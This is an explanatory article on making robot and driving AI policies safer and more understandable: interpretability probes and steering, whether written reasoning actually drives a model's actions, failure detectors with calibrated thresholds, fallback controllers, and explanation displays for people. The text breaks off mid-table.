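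Grant and colleagues trained over 520 of these networks, keeping 64 values at a time, and found 79 named concepts for motions, objects and spatial relations. Switching off a single feature had no effect on the robot for 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. They think the models store each concept in several features. But in most layers of the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T, switching off a feature cut the success rate by half or more for at least 40% of the combinations. If removing a feature stops the robot working, the robot may need that feature for the named concept, or to move at all.

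The rebuilt activations can also be misleading. When the researchers averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 actions in each chunk, the autoencoder still accounted for more than 95% of the variation. But when they put the rebuilt activations back into the model, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The missing few per cent contained the information the robot needed to tell approaching an object from gripping it. An assessor who sees only the statistical score would think the reconstruction was nearly perfect, so she should ask how well the robot performs with the rebuilt activations.

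A feature that doesn't control the robot's motion can still be useful for detecting failures, because a detector only needs to predict them. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) uses such features to predict failures in OpenVLA, another VLA.

### Steering a robot from the inside

Activation steering changes the activations on purpose while the robot runs, so it is both an intervention test and a possible control.

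In certain layers of a model, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the running result, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) compared these lists with the model's vocabulary to find the words each list matched most closely. They then grouped neurons whose lists matched words such as "slow" or "up", and held each group at a fixed strength while the robot worked.

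In tests of OpenVLA on ten long tasks in LIBERO, activating the "fast" neurons moved the gripper 27.7% farther on average than activating the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from almost nothing to large across settings.

The researchers tested a model called π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm, with ten runs for each setting. They first trained it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling which were which. When the robot carried a toy penguin to a basket, steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest movements, but the "high" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified actions while the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done at each moment, so they didn't test whether steering changed the arm's actual speed. The "slow" neurons shortened the calculated movements, but the "fast" neurons didn't lengthen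 them.

Buurmeijer and colleagues start from a probe, which they call an observer, and add the smallest correction that brings its reading within a chosen range. If the reading ŷ is above the upper limit, the correction is

u = (limit − ŷ) × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a list has only two activations, with weights 3 and 4, and the observer predicts that the arm will lift an object 0.16 m when the limit is 0.10 m. The squared weights add up to 25, so the correction is −0.06 × (3, 4) / 25, or (−0.0072, −0.0096). Adding it lowers the reading by 3 × 0.0072 + 4 × 0.0096 = 0.06 m, exactly to the limit. If the reading is already within range, the method changes nothing.

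The method brings the observer's reading into range by construction, but the arm may not follow. The researchers tested whether it does with π0.5, using 100 runs for the bottle task and 50 for each of the others. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Asked for in the instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Observer and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
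| Hold a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The correction added only about 1% to the computing time. The improvements are large, and the arm clearly responds to the signal. As with the eight gallbladders, though, a perfect score is no guarantee, since a robot that picked up the fork 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of never doing so in 50 runs. For limits on height, cutting off the commanded movement at the limit also worked well, and an engineer can check that kind of limit without understanding the network.

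Steering controls a robot's behaviour better than it explains it. A correction that makes the robot take the handle doesn't show why it took the rim before, because adding a signal can change behaviour that the signal doesn't normally cause. To find out, an engineer would have to remove the suspected signal in an ordinary run and see whether the behaviour stops. *VLA-Trace* (2026) similarly distinguishes blocking a pathway, which tests whether the model needs it, from restoring activations, which tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour.

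Steering can improve a robot's performance even if no one knows why it was failing. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate the activations of successful and failed runs, then used the classifiers' weights to steer π0.5. Its average success rate on 15 altered tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. For each task, they had to test whether adding or subtracting the signal worked better. They warn that a direction that predicts failure may not cause it.

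### Small datasets and action modules that start from noise

The Physical AI Safety Institute, which counts the study by Häon and colleagues as its own work, expects that sparse autoencoders may have limited success on VLAs because public robot datasets are small and narrow. If every recorded grip took place on the same table, a feature that an engineer labels "gripping" may actually represent that table. Häon and colleagues avoided this problem by using neurons already in the model, which required no extra data. But they found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

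The institute also doubts that tools designed for language models will work on action modules based on diffusion. Such a module starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement in several small steps. In flow matching, the variant that π0.5 uses, training mixes a random start x₀ with a correct movement x₁:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and the module learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from the mixture. If the random start is 8 and the correct value is 2, it should predict −6.

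This multiplies what an engineer has to examine. Lei and colleagues saved the activations for every layer, refinement step and action in a chunk, which comes to about 55 million numbers for a run of 30 time steps. The random start can also change the movement, so one changed run proves little. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) therefore repeats each swap with eight different random starts.

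Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) have since shown, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, that intervention tests can work on these modules. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments, then restored the original activations one layer at a time in the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured how much the predicted movement recovered. Removing the instruction or reversing a direction such as "left" had a strong effect on both models, while replacing a word with a more general one or naming an object that wasn't there had comparatively little. A faster approximation of the test agreed well with the full version for GR00T but not for π0.5, so a shortcut validated on one model may not work on another. The robots didn't move in this study, so it doesn't show how much these differences would matter over a whole task.

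### Models that write before they move

Some models generate a sentence about what they are going to do, which is easier to understand than their internal signals. They produce this text one token at a time, and the part of the model that plans the movement can then use the text along with the images, or ignore it.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 takes 70 milliseconds to write out its reasoning, and in that time a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 2.1 metres. This small delay is worthwhile if the text improves the driving or gives engineers a reliable record, but not if the text only describes the driving without affecting it.

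In the gallbladder robot built by Kim and colleagues, an upper network issues plain-language instructions, and a lower network turns them and the camera images into movement. Because the instructions are part of the control system, a surgeon can replace one she disagrees with, but this helps only if the lower network follows the replacement.

A model can also control a robot by writing code. Häon and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, which can do this for a task it hasn't practised. If the robot runs that code, changing a line changes what the robot does. A person can read the code as an accurate account of the commands, but it doesn't show why the model wrote them.

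### Whether driving depends on the written reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, studied driving models that write their reasoning and then a path. They assembled about 50,000 examples from real driving in 61 kinds of situation. Each example had camera images, a text description of the car's speed, past positions and route, a written explanation, and the path the human driver took. They then trained several versions of the models, leaving out a different component each time.

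Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of the planned paths, but leaving out the text about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. A version that received only that text, with no images or reasoning, planned as well as the full version or better. A car's recent motion is often a good guide to its next few seconds, so a model can score well by continuing what the car was already doing, even though it would not react to a child stepping into the road.

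The comparison between versions shows that good scores don't require the reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model with reasoning ignores it. A model that never learned to write reasoning may have found another way to plan. Song and colleagues also measured how much weight the model gave to each part of its text while writing the path, and most of that weight went to the car's motion and route. This supports their view that the reasoning is a by-product, but a direct test would change the reasoning inside a trained model.

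The training explanations may have contributed to the problem. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote them after seeing the path that the driver later took. Reviewers checked about 5,000 and rejected only two, so the explanations were plausible. But a model trained on explanations written after the fact learns to produce text that suits a path, whether or not the path depends on the text.

### Testing one written reason

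Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres a second when its model outputs the text "A bus is pulling out, so slow down" and a plan to slow to 6 metres a second over the next three seconds. An engineer replays the recording with different combinations of image and text. The speeds are invented.

| Images | Text supplied to the planner | Planned speed after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bus present | The model's own sentence | 6.0 m/s |
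| Bus present | The same meaning in other words | 6.1 m/s |
| Bus present | "The road is clear, so keep going." | 6.6 m/s |
| Bus erased | The model's own sentence | 11.1 m/s |
| Bus erased | "The road is clear, so keep going." | 12.0 m/s |

Changing both the image and the text raises the planned speed by 6 metres a second. Changing only the text adds 0.6 when the bus is there and 0.9 when it isn't, so the text accounts for 10% to 15% of the slowing. The rewording in the second row adds 0.1, which gives the engineer an idea of how much the speed varies when the meaning stays the same. She should repeat each row with several random starts to see whether 0.6 is more than noise.

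The sentence in this example is a faithful explanation, because erasing the bus makes the car keep its speed. But the information about the bus reached the planner mainly through the images, so nothing in the model's design prevents it from writing about a bus while the car slows for something else. Each sentence therefore needs its own check, unlike the concept scores in CW-Net.

If the third row had shown 11.5 metres a second, the written reasoning would be controlling the car's motion. Engineers could then trust it as an account of the decision, but the car would drive at the bus if the model wrongly wrote that the road was clear. Developers who make the reasoning control the motion have to test the reasoning as thoroughly as the brakes.

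Such edits can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a picture of a bus is combined with a sentence about a clear road, for example, the model may respond oddly to the contradiction. Smaller edits, such as changing "slow down" to "slow down slightly", make a fairer test.

### Training text and motion to agree

NVIDIA made Alpamayo-R1's text match its driving more closely by rewarding agreement between the two. Song and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and a correctly formatted answer. None of those rewards required the reasoning to match the path, and the mismatch remained. The two results suggest that developers have to reward agreement explicitly. But a model can earn that reward by choosing a path first and then writing text to match it.

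Making a robot arm write its answer before moving has had limited success. For *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), researchers trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to write which of several blocks answered a question before reaching for one. It chose the right block more often than a similar model that wrote nothing, but its success rate remained low, and its movements didn't reliably match its written choice. More varied training data can help. Hou and Zhao added examples that paired the same table layout with different instructions. Success on the changed instructions rose from 0% to 90% when they trained on a single task, but only to 28% when they trained on many.

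The gap matters most when someone wants to correct a robot in words. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as a correction during the task. Current VLAs didn't clearly follow the second kind, even when they were designed to follow instructions better. The gallbladder robot may do better than these general-purpose models, because its upper network outputs corrections as well as ordinary steps. A hospital can test this on a practice organ before the robot operates on its first patient. The surgeon can replace "move the left gripper closer to me" with "move the left gripper away from me" at unannounced moments, and count how often the gripper changes direction within three seconds.

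## Detecting a failure in progress and switching to a simpler controller

An explanation can't help a person who doesn't have time to read it. When the deadline is under a second, only another automatic system can respond in time. One option is a failure detector, which scores during each run how likely the policy is to be failing. Another is a fallback controller, a simpler controller that engineers have checked in advance and that takes over or overrules the policy when the machine is about to cross a limit. Neither requires identifying why the policy is failing.

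Vision-language-action models (VLAs) need failure detectors because they often fail on tasks outside their training. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80% to 90% on tasks the models were trained on and 30% to 60% on new ones. Most earlier detectors worked for a single task, but nobody can record failures for every instruction a household might give a robot. Gu and colleagues therefore trained one detector on several tasks and tested it on others.

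### How SAFE scores a run

Like a probe, the SAFE detector takes a VLA's activations as input, but it predicts the outcome of the run instead of a fact about the scene.

1. Engineers run the VLA many times on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. They don't have to mark the moment when something went wrong.
2. At each step, they save the activations of the last layer, just before the model turns them into a movement.
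3. They train a network of two layers to convert each list of activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the numbers up in failed runs and down in successful ones.
4. During a new run, the detector adds up the numbers so far and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, the score at step t is

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where e₁ to e_t are the activations at each step, g is the small network and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. The alarm sounds when s_t > δ_t. The threshold δ_t varies with time because the total grows even in a successful run.

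A running total can be slow to react to a late failure. In an invented example, the small network outputs 0.1 per step while the robot is working normally, and the threshold rises by 0.2 per step. After 20 steps, the score is 2.0 and the threshold is 4.0. The robot then drops a pot, and the output jumps to 0.8 per step. The score passes the threshold four steps later, at 5.2 against 4.8. If the robot had dropped the pot after 100 steps, with the score at 10 and the threshold at 20, the score would have taken 17 steps to pass the threshold.

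The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step, or under 1% of the VLA's computing time, and usually takes less than a minute to train. Gu and colleagues also built a version with an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier steps, and this version performed about as well in simulation.

In some simulations, failed runs of different tasks produced similar activations, which helps explain why a detector can work on a task it wasn't trained on. This may be partly because the runs failed in similar ways. When π0-FAST failed in simulation, for example, its arm typically moved unstably and left the camera's view. On a real arm with more varied tasks, the activations of failed and successful runs overlapped much more.

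### How well SAFE separates failures from successes

Gu and colleagues measured performance with ROC-AUC, the area under a curve that plots detected failures against false alarms for every possible threshold. This area equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and a perfect detector gives 100.

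Across four simulated tests, SAFE averaged 78.0 on tasks that were new to the detector, meaning it ranked the failed run above the successful one in about 78 of 100 pairs. The best alternative averaged 73.9. It only compared each list of activations with the most similar ones from past successes and failures, so much of the useful information was already in the activations.

Detecting failures was harder on the real robot. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, including closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth. SAFE scored 86.8 on the tasks used for its training but only 64.2 on new ones, where the best alternative scored 60.3. On the new tasks, SAFE put more than a third of pairs in the wrong order.

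A detector can also score well without recognizing failure. In the LIBERO simulator, a successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time runs out, so a detector that only counted seconds would separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing all runs of a task over the same length of time.

In one simulated test, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to a difficult starting scene rather than to a mistake. Such a warning is still useful because the robot can ask for help before it touches anything.

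### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Somebody still has to choose a threshold. Conformal calibration sets it from past runs so that the rate of false alarms has a stated upper limit. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a simple version with one fixed threshold:

1. Record N successful runs and note the highest score in each.
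2. Sort these N scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, α, and calculate k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the k-th score in the list as the threshold.

With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 51, or 3.9%.

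SAFE uses a version in which the threshold follows the normal course of a run:

δ_t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at step t, and h_t is a margin wide enough that the chosen share of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish.

Both versions guarantee that, if a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, the chance of any alarm during the run is at most α. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. With α set to 5%, a detector that gave each run a random score would also keep false alarms within 5%, but it would detect only about 5% of failures.

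Requiring new runs to resemble old ones is also a strong condition. Gu and colleagues deliberately broke it by calibrating SAFE on familiar tasks and testing it on new ones. On three of their five benchmarks, the detector raised more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed. A new lamp above the workbench or a worn gripper could have the same effect, and nothing in the calibration would show that it was no longer valid.

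Under the simple rule, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 19 successful calibration runs. Lee and Har used 20 in their test on a real arm, so their threshold was the highest of the 20 scores. The limit holds on average over many possible sets of 20 runs, but an engineer has only one set. There is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that her threshold will produce false alarms in more than 10% of successful runs. She can reduce this risk by recording more runs.

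### Why half the alarms can be wrong

More than half of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false alarm rate is only 5%, because most runs of a working robot succeed and any successful run can trigger a false alarm. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and fails in 50 of them. If the detector catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 950 successes, it raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

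The result depends heavily on how often the robot fails.

| Share of runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 100 | 94% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 10 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 2 | 14% |

Many published tests are close to the first row. OpenVLA, for example, succeeded in 53.7% of the simulated runs that Gu and colleagues used. A customer would want a robot closer to the third row, where six out of seven alarms from the same detector would be false. As the policy improves, a smaller share of the detector's alarms will be correct unless the detector improves too.

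An engineer could use a stricter threshold. For 90% of alarms in the second row to be correct, only four or five of the 950 successes could trigger false alarms, a rate of about 0.47%. The simple calibration rule would then require at least 213 successful runs. The stricter threshold would probably also miss more failures.

She could also make the response to an alarm less disruptive. If the robot pauses for five seconds to check again, 48 false alarms in 1,000 runs add up to four minutes of delay. If each alarm stops an operation and calls a surgeon, 48 are far too many, and people may start to ignore them.

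### Detectors for changed conditions

SAFE's calibration runs may not resemble its working conditions, and several later detectors address this problem. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAFE's general design but adds new runs to the original ones used for training and calibration. In the new runs, the robot tries the task again with extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction.

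On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, this raised ROC-AUC from 0.55 to 0.67 on a scale of 0 to 1. Rajaprakash and colleagues calculated ROC-AUC from a limited range of calibrated thresholds, so their figures can't be compared with those of Gu and colleagues. With another policy, π0, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. About 58% of those runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, and by that measure neither detector was worth using with π0. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in arbitrary ways.

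Lee and Har instead make four copies of the VLA, add small random changes to some of each copy's weights, and compare the movements that the copies and the original propose. If the training data clearly determined the right movement, these changes should make little difference, so wide disagreement suggests that the model is in a situation its training barely covered. The detector needs no training of its own, but Lee and Har used failed runs to choose the size of the random changes. On a real arm, they used 20 successful runs and 10 failed ones.

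In 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered scenes or objects of a different colour or size, the detector's ROC-AUC averaged 0.866, compared with 0.814 for a method that keeps the model fixed and varies the random start of each movement. In one group of tests with moved objects, however, the detector's ROC-AUC was only 0.640. In one failure, the robot took a bowl to the place where the plate had stood during training, and the detector's score crossed the threshold before the task failed.

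On a real robot arm, Lee and Har's detector did worse than a simpler novelty detector, which measures only how unfamiliar the model's internal activations are. They trained and calibrated with a green cup, then tested with a black one. Their detector scored 0.862 and the novelty detector scored 0.948, though the novelty detector had averaged 0.736 in the simulations. They suggest that unfamiliarity and failure go together more closely when the robot has a single, narrow task. A novelty detector may therefore work well for a factory robot that picks one kind of part, but a household robot would often trigger it by succeeding at something new.

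### Warning before the failure happens

An alarm is most useful while the robot can still change course. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two signs of trouble, unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. To measure uncertainty, the method samples many possible movements from the policy for the same moment. Widely scattered movements suggest that the policy is uncertain, but a clean split between going left and going right around an obstacle is no cause for concern, since both may work.

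The detector considers only recent steps, so it reacts faster than one that uses a running total. It raises an alarm only when both signs exceed their thresholds. In five simulated and real tasks, the best version caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the run, but it also raised alarms in 35% of successful runs. The formal guarantee doesn't cover that version's threshold. With a threshold that the guarantee covers, the detector caught 72% of failures, on average 47% of the way through, and raised alarms in 16% of successful runs. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, the detector with the uncovered threshold caught every failure but also interrupted 95% of successful runs.

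At those rates, the best version would raise about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones in the example of 1,000 runs with 5% failures. The rates come from tests with deliberately altered conditions, so routine work would probably produce fewer false alarms.

SAFE's training raises the score at every step of a failed run, even though the robot may have done everything right until it missed the last grasp. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train the detector so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. They also train the average score after the sharpest rise to exceed the average before it. The detector can then learn when failures begin without anyone marking the moment.

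Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left undisturbed. On a real robot arm doing new tasks with cubes, the detector's balanced accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 79.7% for SAFE. On the cube tasks used in training, SAFE scored higher, at 99.2% compared with 96.6%. These figures are averages over false alarm limits of 15% to 25%, and a limit of 20% would still allow 190 false alarms in 950 successes.

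Park and colleagues also tried using a general vision-language model to detect robot failures from video. It took 2.343 seconds per step, while their own detector took 0.001 seconds and was more accurate. A car moving at 30 metres a second would travel about 70 metres in the time the vision-language model took to process one step.

A robot can appear to be working normally when it chooses movements that will lead to failure. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore score the proposed movements before the robot carries them out. They train a detector to recognise failure from camera images. A second network predicts how the detector's internal description of the scene will change if the robot makes the proposed movements, and the same detector scores that prediction. The system raises an alarm if the score for either the present or the predicted scene is too high.

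With OpenVLA in simulation, the first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 64% for SAFE. Both averages count a missed failure as 100%. The camera detector alone averaged 45% and the prediction alone 41%, so combining them gave earlier alarms. With π0, however, SAFE's alarms came slightly earlier, at 38% against 40%, and the two methods were about equally accurate.

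The published figures don't give a reliable ranking of these detectors. On the same ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, Liu and colleagues measured SAFE's balanced accuracy at 68.7%, while Park and colleagues measured 82.3% on practised tasks and 77.5% on new ones. The two teams used different thresholds and divided the runs differently, and a buyer's robot will differ from both test setups. The buyer would have to test the candidates on runs from that robot, at a false alarm rate they can accept.

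### Handing control to a simpler controller

A person may be too slow to choose a response to an alarm, so the machine may need to switch controllers automatically. An arrangement called Simplex combines a capable learned controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have checked, and a switch between them. The learned controller keeps control as long as the simple one could still bring the machine to safety. The switch has to act before that becomes impossible, so it must account for where the machine could be by the next check as well as where it is now.

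Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a formula that such a switch could use for a warehouse robot. The robot's stopping distance is

d_stop = vτ + v² / (2a) + d_margin

where v is its speed, τ is the delay before the brakes respond, a is the braking deceleration and d_margin is a safety margin. At 1.2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. If the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot can cover another 0.12 m between checks. The brakes should therefore take over when the clear path ahead falls below 1.07 m.

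The engineer has to verify only the braking controller, the switch and the measurements they rely on. The policy can have billions of weights, and its developers can replace it without invalidating the proof, provided that the robot's speed and brakes stay the same. The engineer must also decide when the policy gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the path is a centimetre longer, the two controllers may alternate several times a second.

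A failure detector can also trigger the switch, but a detector that misses one failure in five is a poor last defence against a collision. Measured distance is a much more dependable trigger for avoiding collisions. The detector is more useful for failures that distance sensors cannot register, such as picking up the wrong object.

### Slowing down near a limit

A barrier function replaces the sudden switch with a limit that tightens gradually. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit, such as the distance between an arm and the edge of its permitted region. The machine must then obey

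dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast the distance is changing and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the arm is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If γ is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre a second from half a metre away, and at up to 0.2 metres a second from 10 cm away.

A safety filter applies this rule to every command. If the policy commands 0.8 metres a second when the arm is 25 cm from the limit, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5, the nearest value the rule allows. Commands that already obey the rule pass through unchanged. The arm must be able to brake hard enough to comply. At 1 metre a second, the rule with γ = 2 can require braking at 2 m/s², so if the arm's brakes are weaker than that, the engineer has to choose a smaller γ.

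### How far a factory robot must stay from a person

Factory engineers use a similar calculation to let people walk near a moving arm without a fence. The arm must stop before a person can reach it, even if she walks straight towards it. The required separation is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_b

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed towards her, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and d_b is the distance it travels while braking.

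Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m a second while the robot moves towards her at 1 m a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, then the robot takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. She covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The robot covers 0.10 m before it begins to brake and 0.15 m while braking, so the separation must be at least 0.89 m. Engineers then add allowances for how far a hand can reach before the sensor registers it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

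Most of the 0.89 m comes from the person's walking, but slowing the robot still helps because it stops sooner. At half the speed and with the same braking force, it would stop in 0.15 seconds and about 0.04 m, and the required separation would fall to about 0.49 m. An arm can therefore slow down as a person approaches and stop only if the person keeps coming.

A slow monitor cannot protect her. The vision-language model needed 2.343 seconds for one judgement, and with that as the reaction time, the formula gives a required separation of about 6.7 m.

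### Whether limits make understanding unnecessary

These calculations don't include the policy's reason for moving. An arm that stops 0.89 m from a person protects her whether it was reaching for a part or responding to a shadow. Some engineers conclude that a machine with well-chosen limits doesn't need to be understandable. Their argument is strong for a machine whose main danger is hitting someone, because the limit works in a tenth of a second and engineers can test it without interpreting a neural network.

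However, a limit can fail when the measurements it uses are wrong. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot has an out-of-date map that shows a clear aisle where a pallet now stands. The policy proposes a shortcut, and the speed controller accepts the command because it relies on the same map. He calls this a silent failure, since every component keeps working normally until the robot hits the pallet. He is chief executive of the company STATE16 and may have a commercial interest in the separate checking layer he recommends, but the example doesn't depend on that.

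One proposal is that a machine act only if the movement would be safe in every situation consistent with its sensor readings. If a robot measures 1.1 m of clear path but could be wrong by 0.3 m, it should assume that only 0.8 m is clear. That is too short for travelling at 1.2 metres a second, which requires 0.95 m, but enough for 1 metre a second, which requires 0.76 m. This method handles errors of a known size, but not obstacles that the sensors miss completely.

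Limits also protect only against dangers that someone has expressed as a measurement. A surgical robot can cut the wrong duct without leaving its permitted region or exceeding its permitted speed and force. A household robot can bring the wrong medicine at a safe speed. To prevent such errors, a developer must check whether the policy identifies the right duct or bottle.

A fallback controller needs a safe state, and stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. A surgical arm that lets go of a bleeding vessel causes immediate harm, and one that freezes may pull on tissue as the patient's breathing moves it. The right response depends on what the robot is doing. Yee and colleagues' network for recognising surgical phases usually identified a different phase from the surgeon when it used the endoscope from the live-animal tests, so a fallback that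 relied on it would often choose the wrong response. An insulin pump is easier to protect because it can return to a preset background dose while the patient checks her glucose.

A good fallback can also hide a bad policy. Motional's backup system, for example, kept stopping the car for cyclists that its planner did not respond to. Suppose a planner fails to brake for one cyclist in 1,000, and the backup fails in one emergency in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the car hits one cyclist in a million. If the planner never brakes for cyclists, the car hits one in 1,000, but on almost every trip it looks just as safe to someone in the driver's seat. The two systems may also fail together, since fog can block the view of a camera they share.

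Engineers who favour limits can reasonably reply that the fallback can have its own sensors, such as a laser scanner independent of the policy's cameras. They can also prepare several fallbacks, so that a car slows down, then pulls over, and stops in its lane only as a last resort. They can point out that understanding depends on sensing too, since an engineer who can follow every step of a readable controller will still be misled if its camera has missed the pallet. A person also cannot stop an arm in 0.1 seconds, however well they understand its controller.

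These replies justify relying on limits at the moment of danger, but people still need to understand the policy beforehand and afterwards. Someone has to know how the policy can fail before choosing what to measure and which fallback to use. The fallback can add to that knowledge if it records every intervention, including the policy's proposed action, the limit that action would have crossed and the sensor readings at the time. A month of records in which the fallback braked for every cyclist would give an engineer good reason to examine the planner, even if nobody had been hurt.

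## Showing explanations to people and testing whether they help

A fallback controller can stop a robot arm without anyone's help, but a surgeon, safety driver or nurse still has to step in for failures that distance sensors don't detect. What the machine shows them can help them decide sooner, but it can also distract them or lead them to believe that a failing machine is working. The designer chooses what to show, when and through which channel, and then has to test with people whether it helps, because people often like displays that don't help them.

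### What to show

A display can show the machine's current state, its intended action, its reason and its confidence. A ward robot carrying medicines might show "waiting at bed 4", "turning left", "trolley blocking the right side" and "90% sure". A visitor in the corridor needs only the intended action, but a nurse who has to judge whether turning left is sensible also needs the reason. The confidence figure is worth showing only if the developers have checked that about nine in ten of the actions labelled 90% succeed.

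Researchers who study automated cars usually compare "what" messages with "why" messages. In the driving-coach experiment in *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024), a "what" message directed the learner to the left edge of a racetrack. A "why" message added that this reduces the traction needed in the curve, a reason the learner can apply to the next bend.

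*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulator experiment in which people drove most safely when given both kinds of message but preferred the reason alone. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that the combination also required the most mental effort.

A display can sometimes help without giving reasons. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested mixed-reality displays with passengers in real vehicles on the road. Showing what the car had perceived made passengers feel safer and improved their awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no reasons. A passenger who sees that the car has marked a pedestrian can work out why it is braking. If the mark is missing, she learns something more important, that the car may not have detected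 the pedestrian.

A wrong explanation can do more damage than no explanation. Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each scene came in three versions that differed only in the message. Average confidence in the car's driving, on a scale of 0 to 10, was 5.16 when the message gave the right action and reason ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"), 3.68 when it gave the right action but a wrong reason, and 2.84 when it got both wrong.

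The researchers found this surprising, because the driving was identical. The participants' reaction may still have been reasonable, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist could misjudge what the pedestrian does next. But if a separate language model writes the messages, a bad caption can make users lose confidence in a good planner. The participants were mostly young, many of them students, and none of them had to intervene, so the ratings don't show how a safety driver would respond.

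### When to show it

An explanation given before an action can help someone predict or prevent it. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), drivers in one study preferred explanations just before the car acted, and people in several others wanted them mainly in risky situations. An explanation given afterwards can still teach people about the system. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers took over from the car and only then learned why they had been asked to. Their understanding of the system improved, and their trust did not fall.

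A designer can therefore split the message, giving the intended action first, in a word or two, and the full reason later, when the driver has time for it.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested what happens when a driverless car delays some messages and drops others. In a virtual car, 41 people aged 19 to 30 sat in the passenger seat and watched the road or used a phone. One version of the car spoke as soon as each of six kinds of event began. The other spoke at once about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds to report a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and kept silent about a pedestrian, a work zone and a mild slowdown.

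| Average rating (1 to 7) | Speaks at every event | Speaks selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
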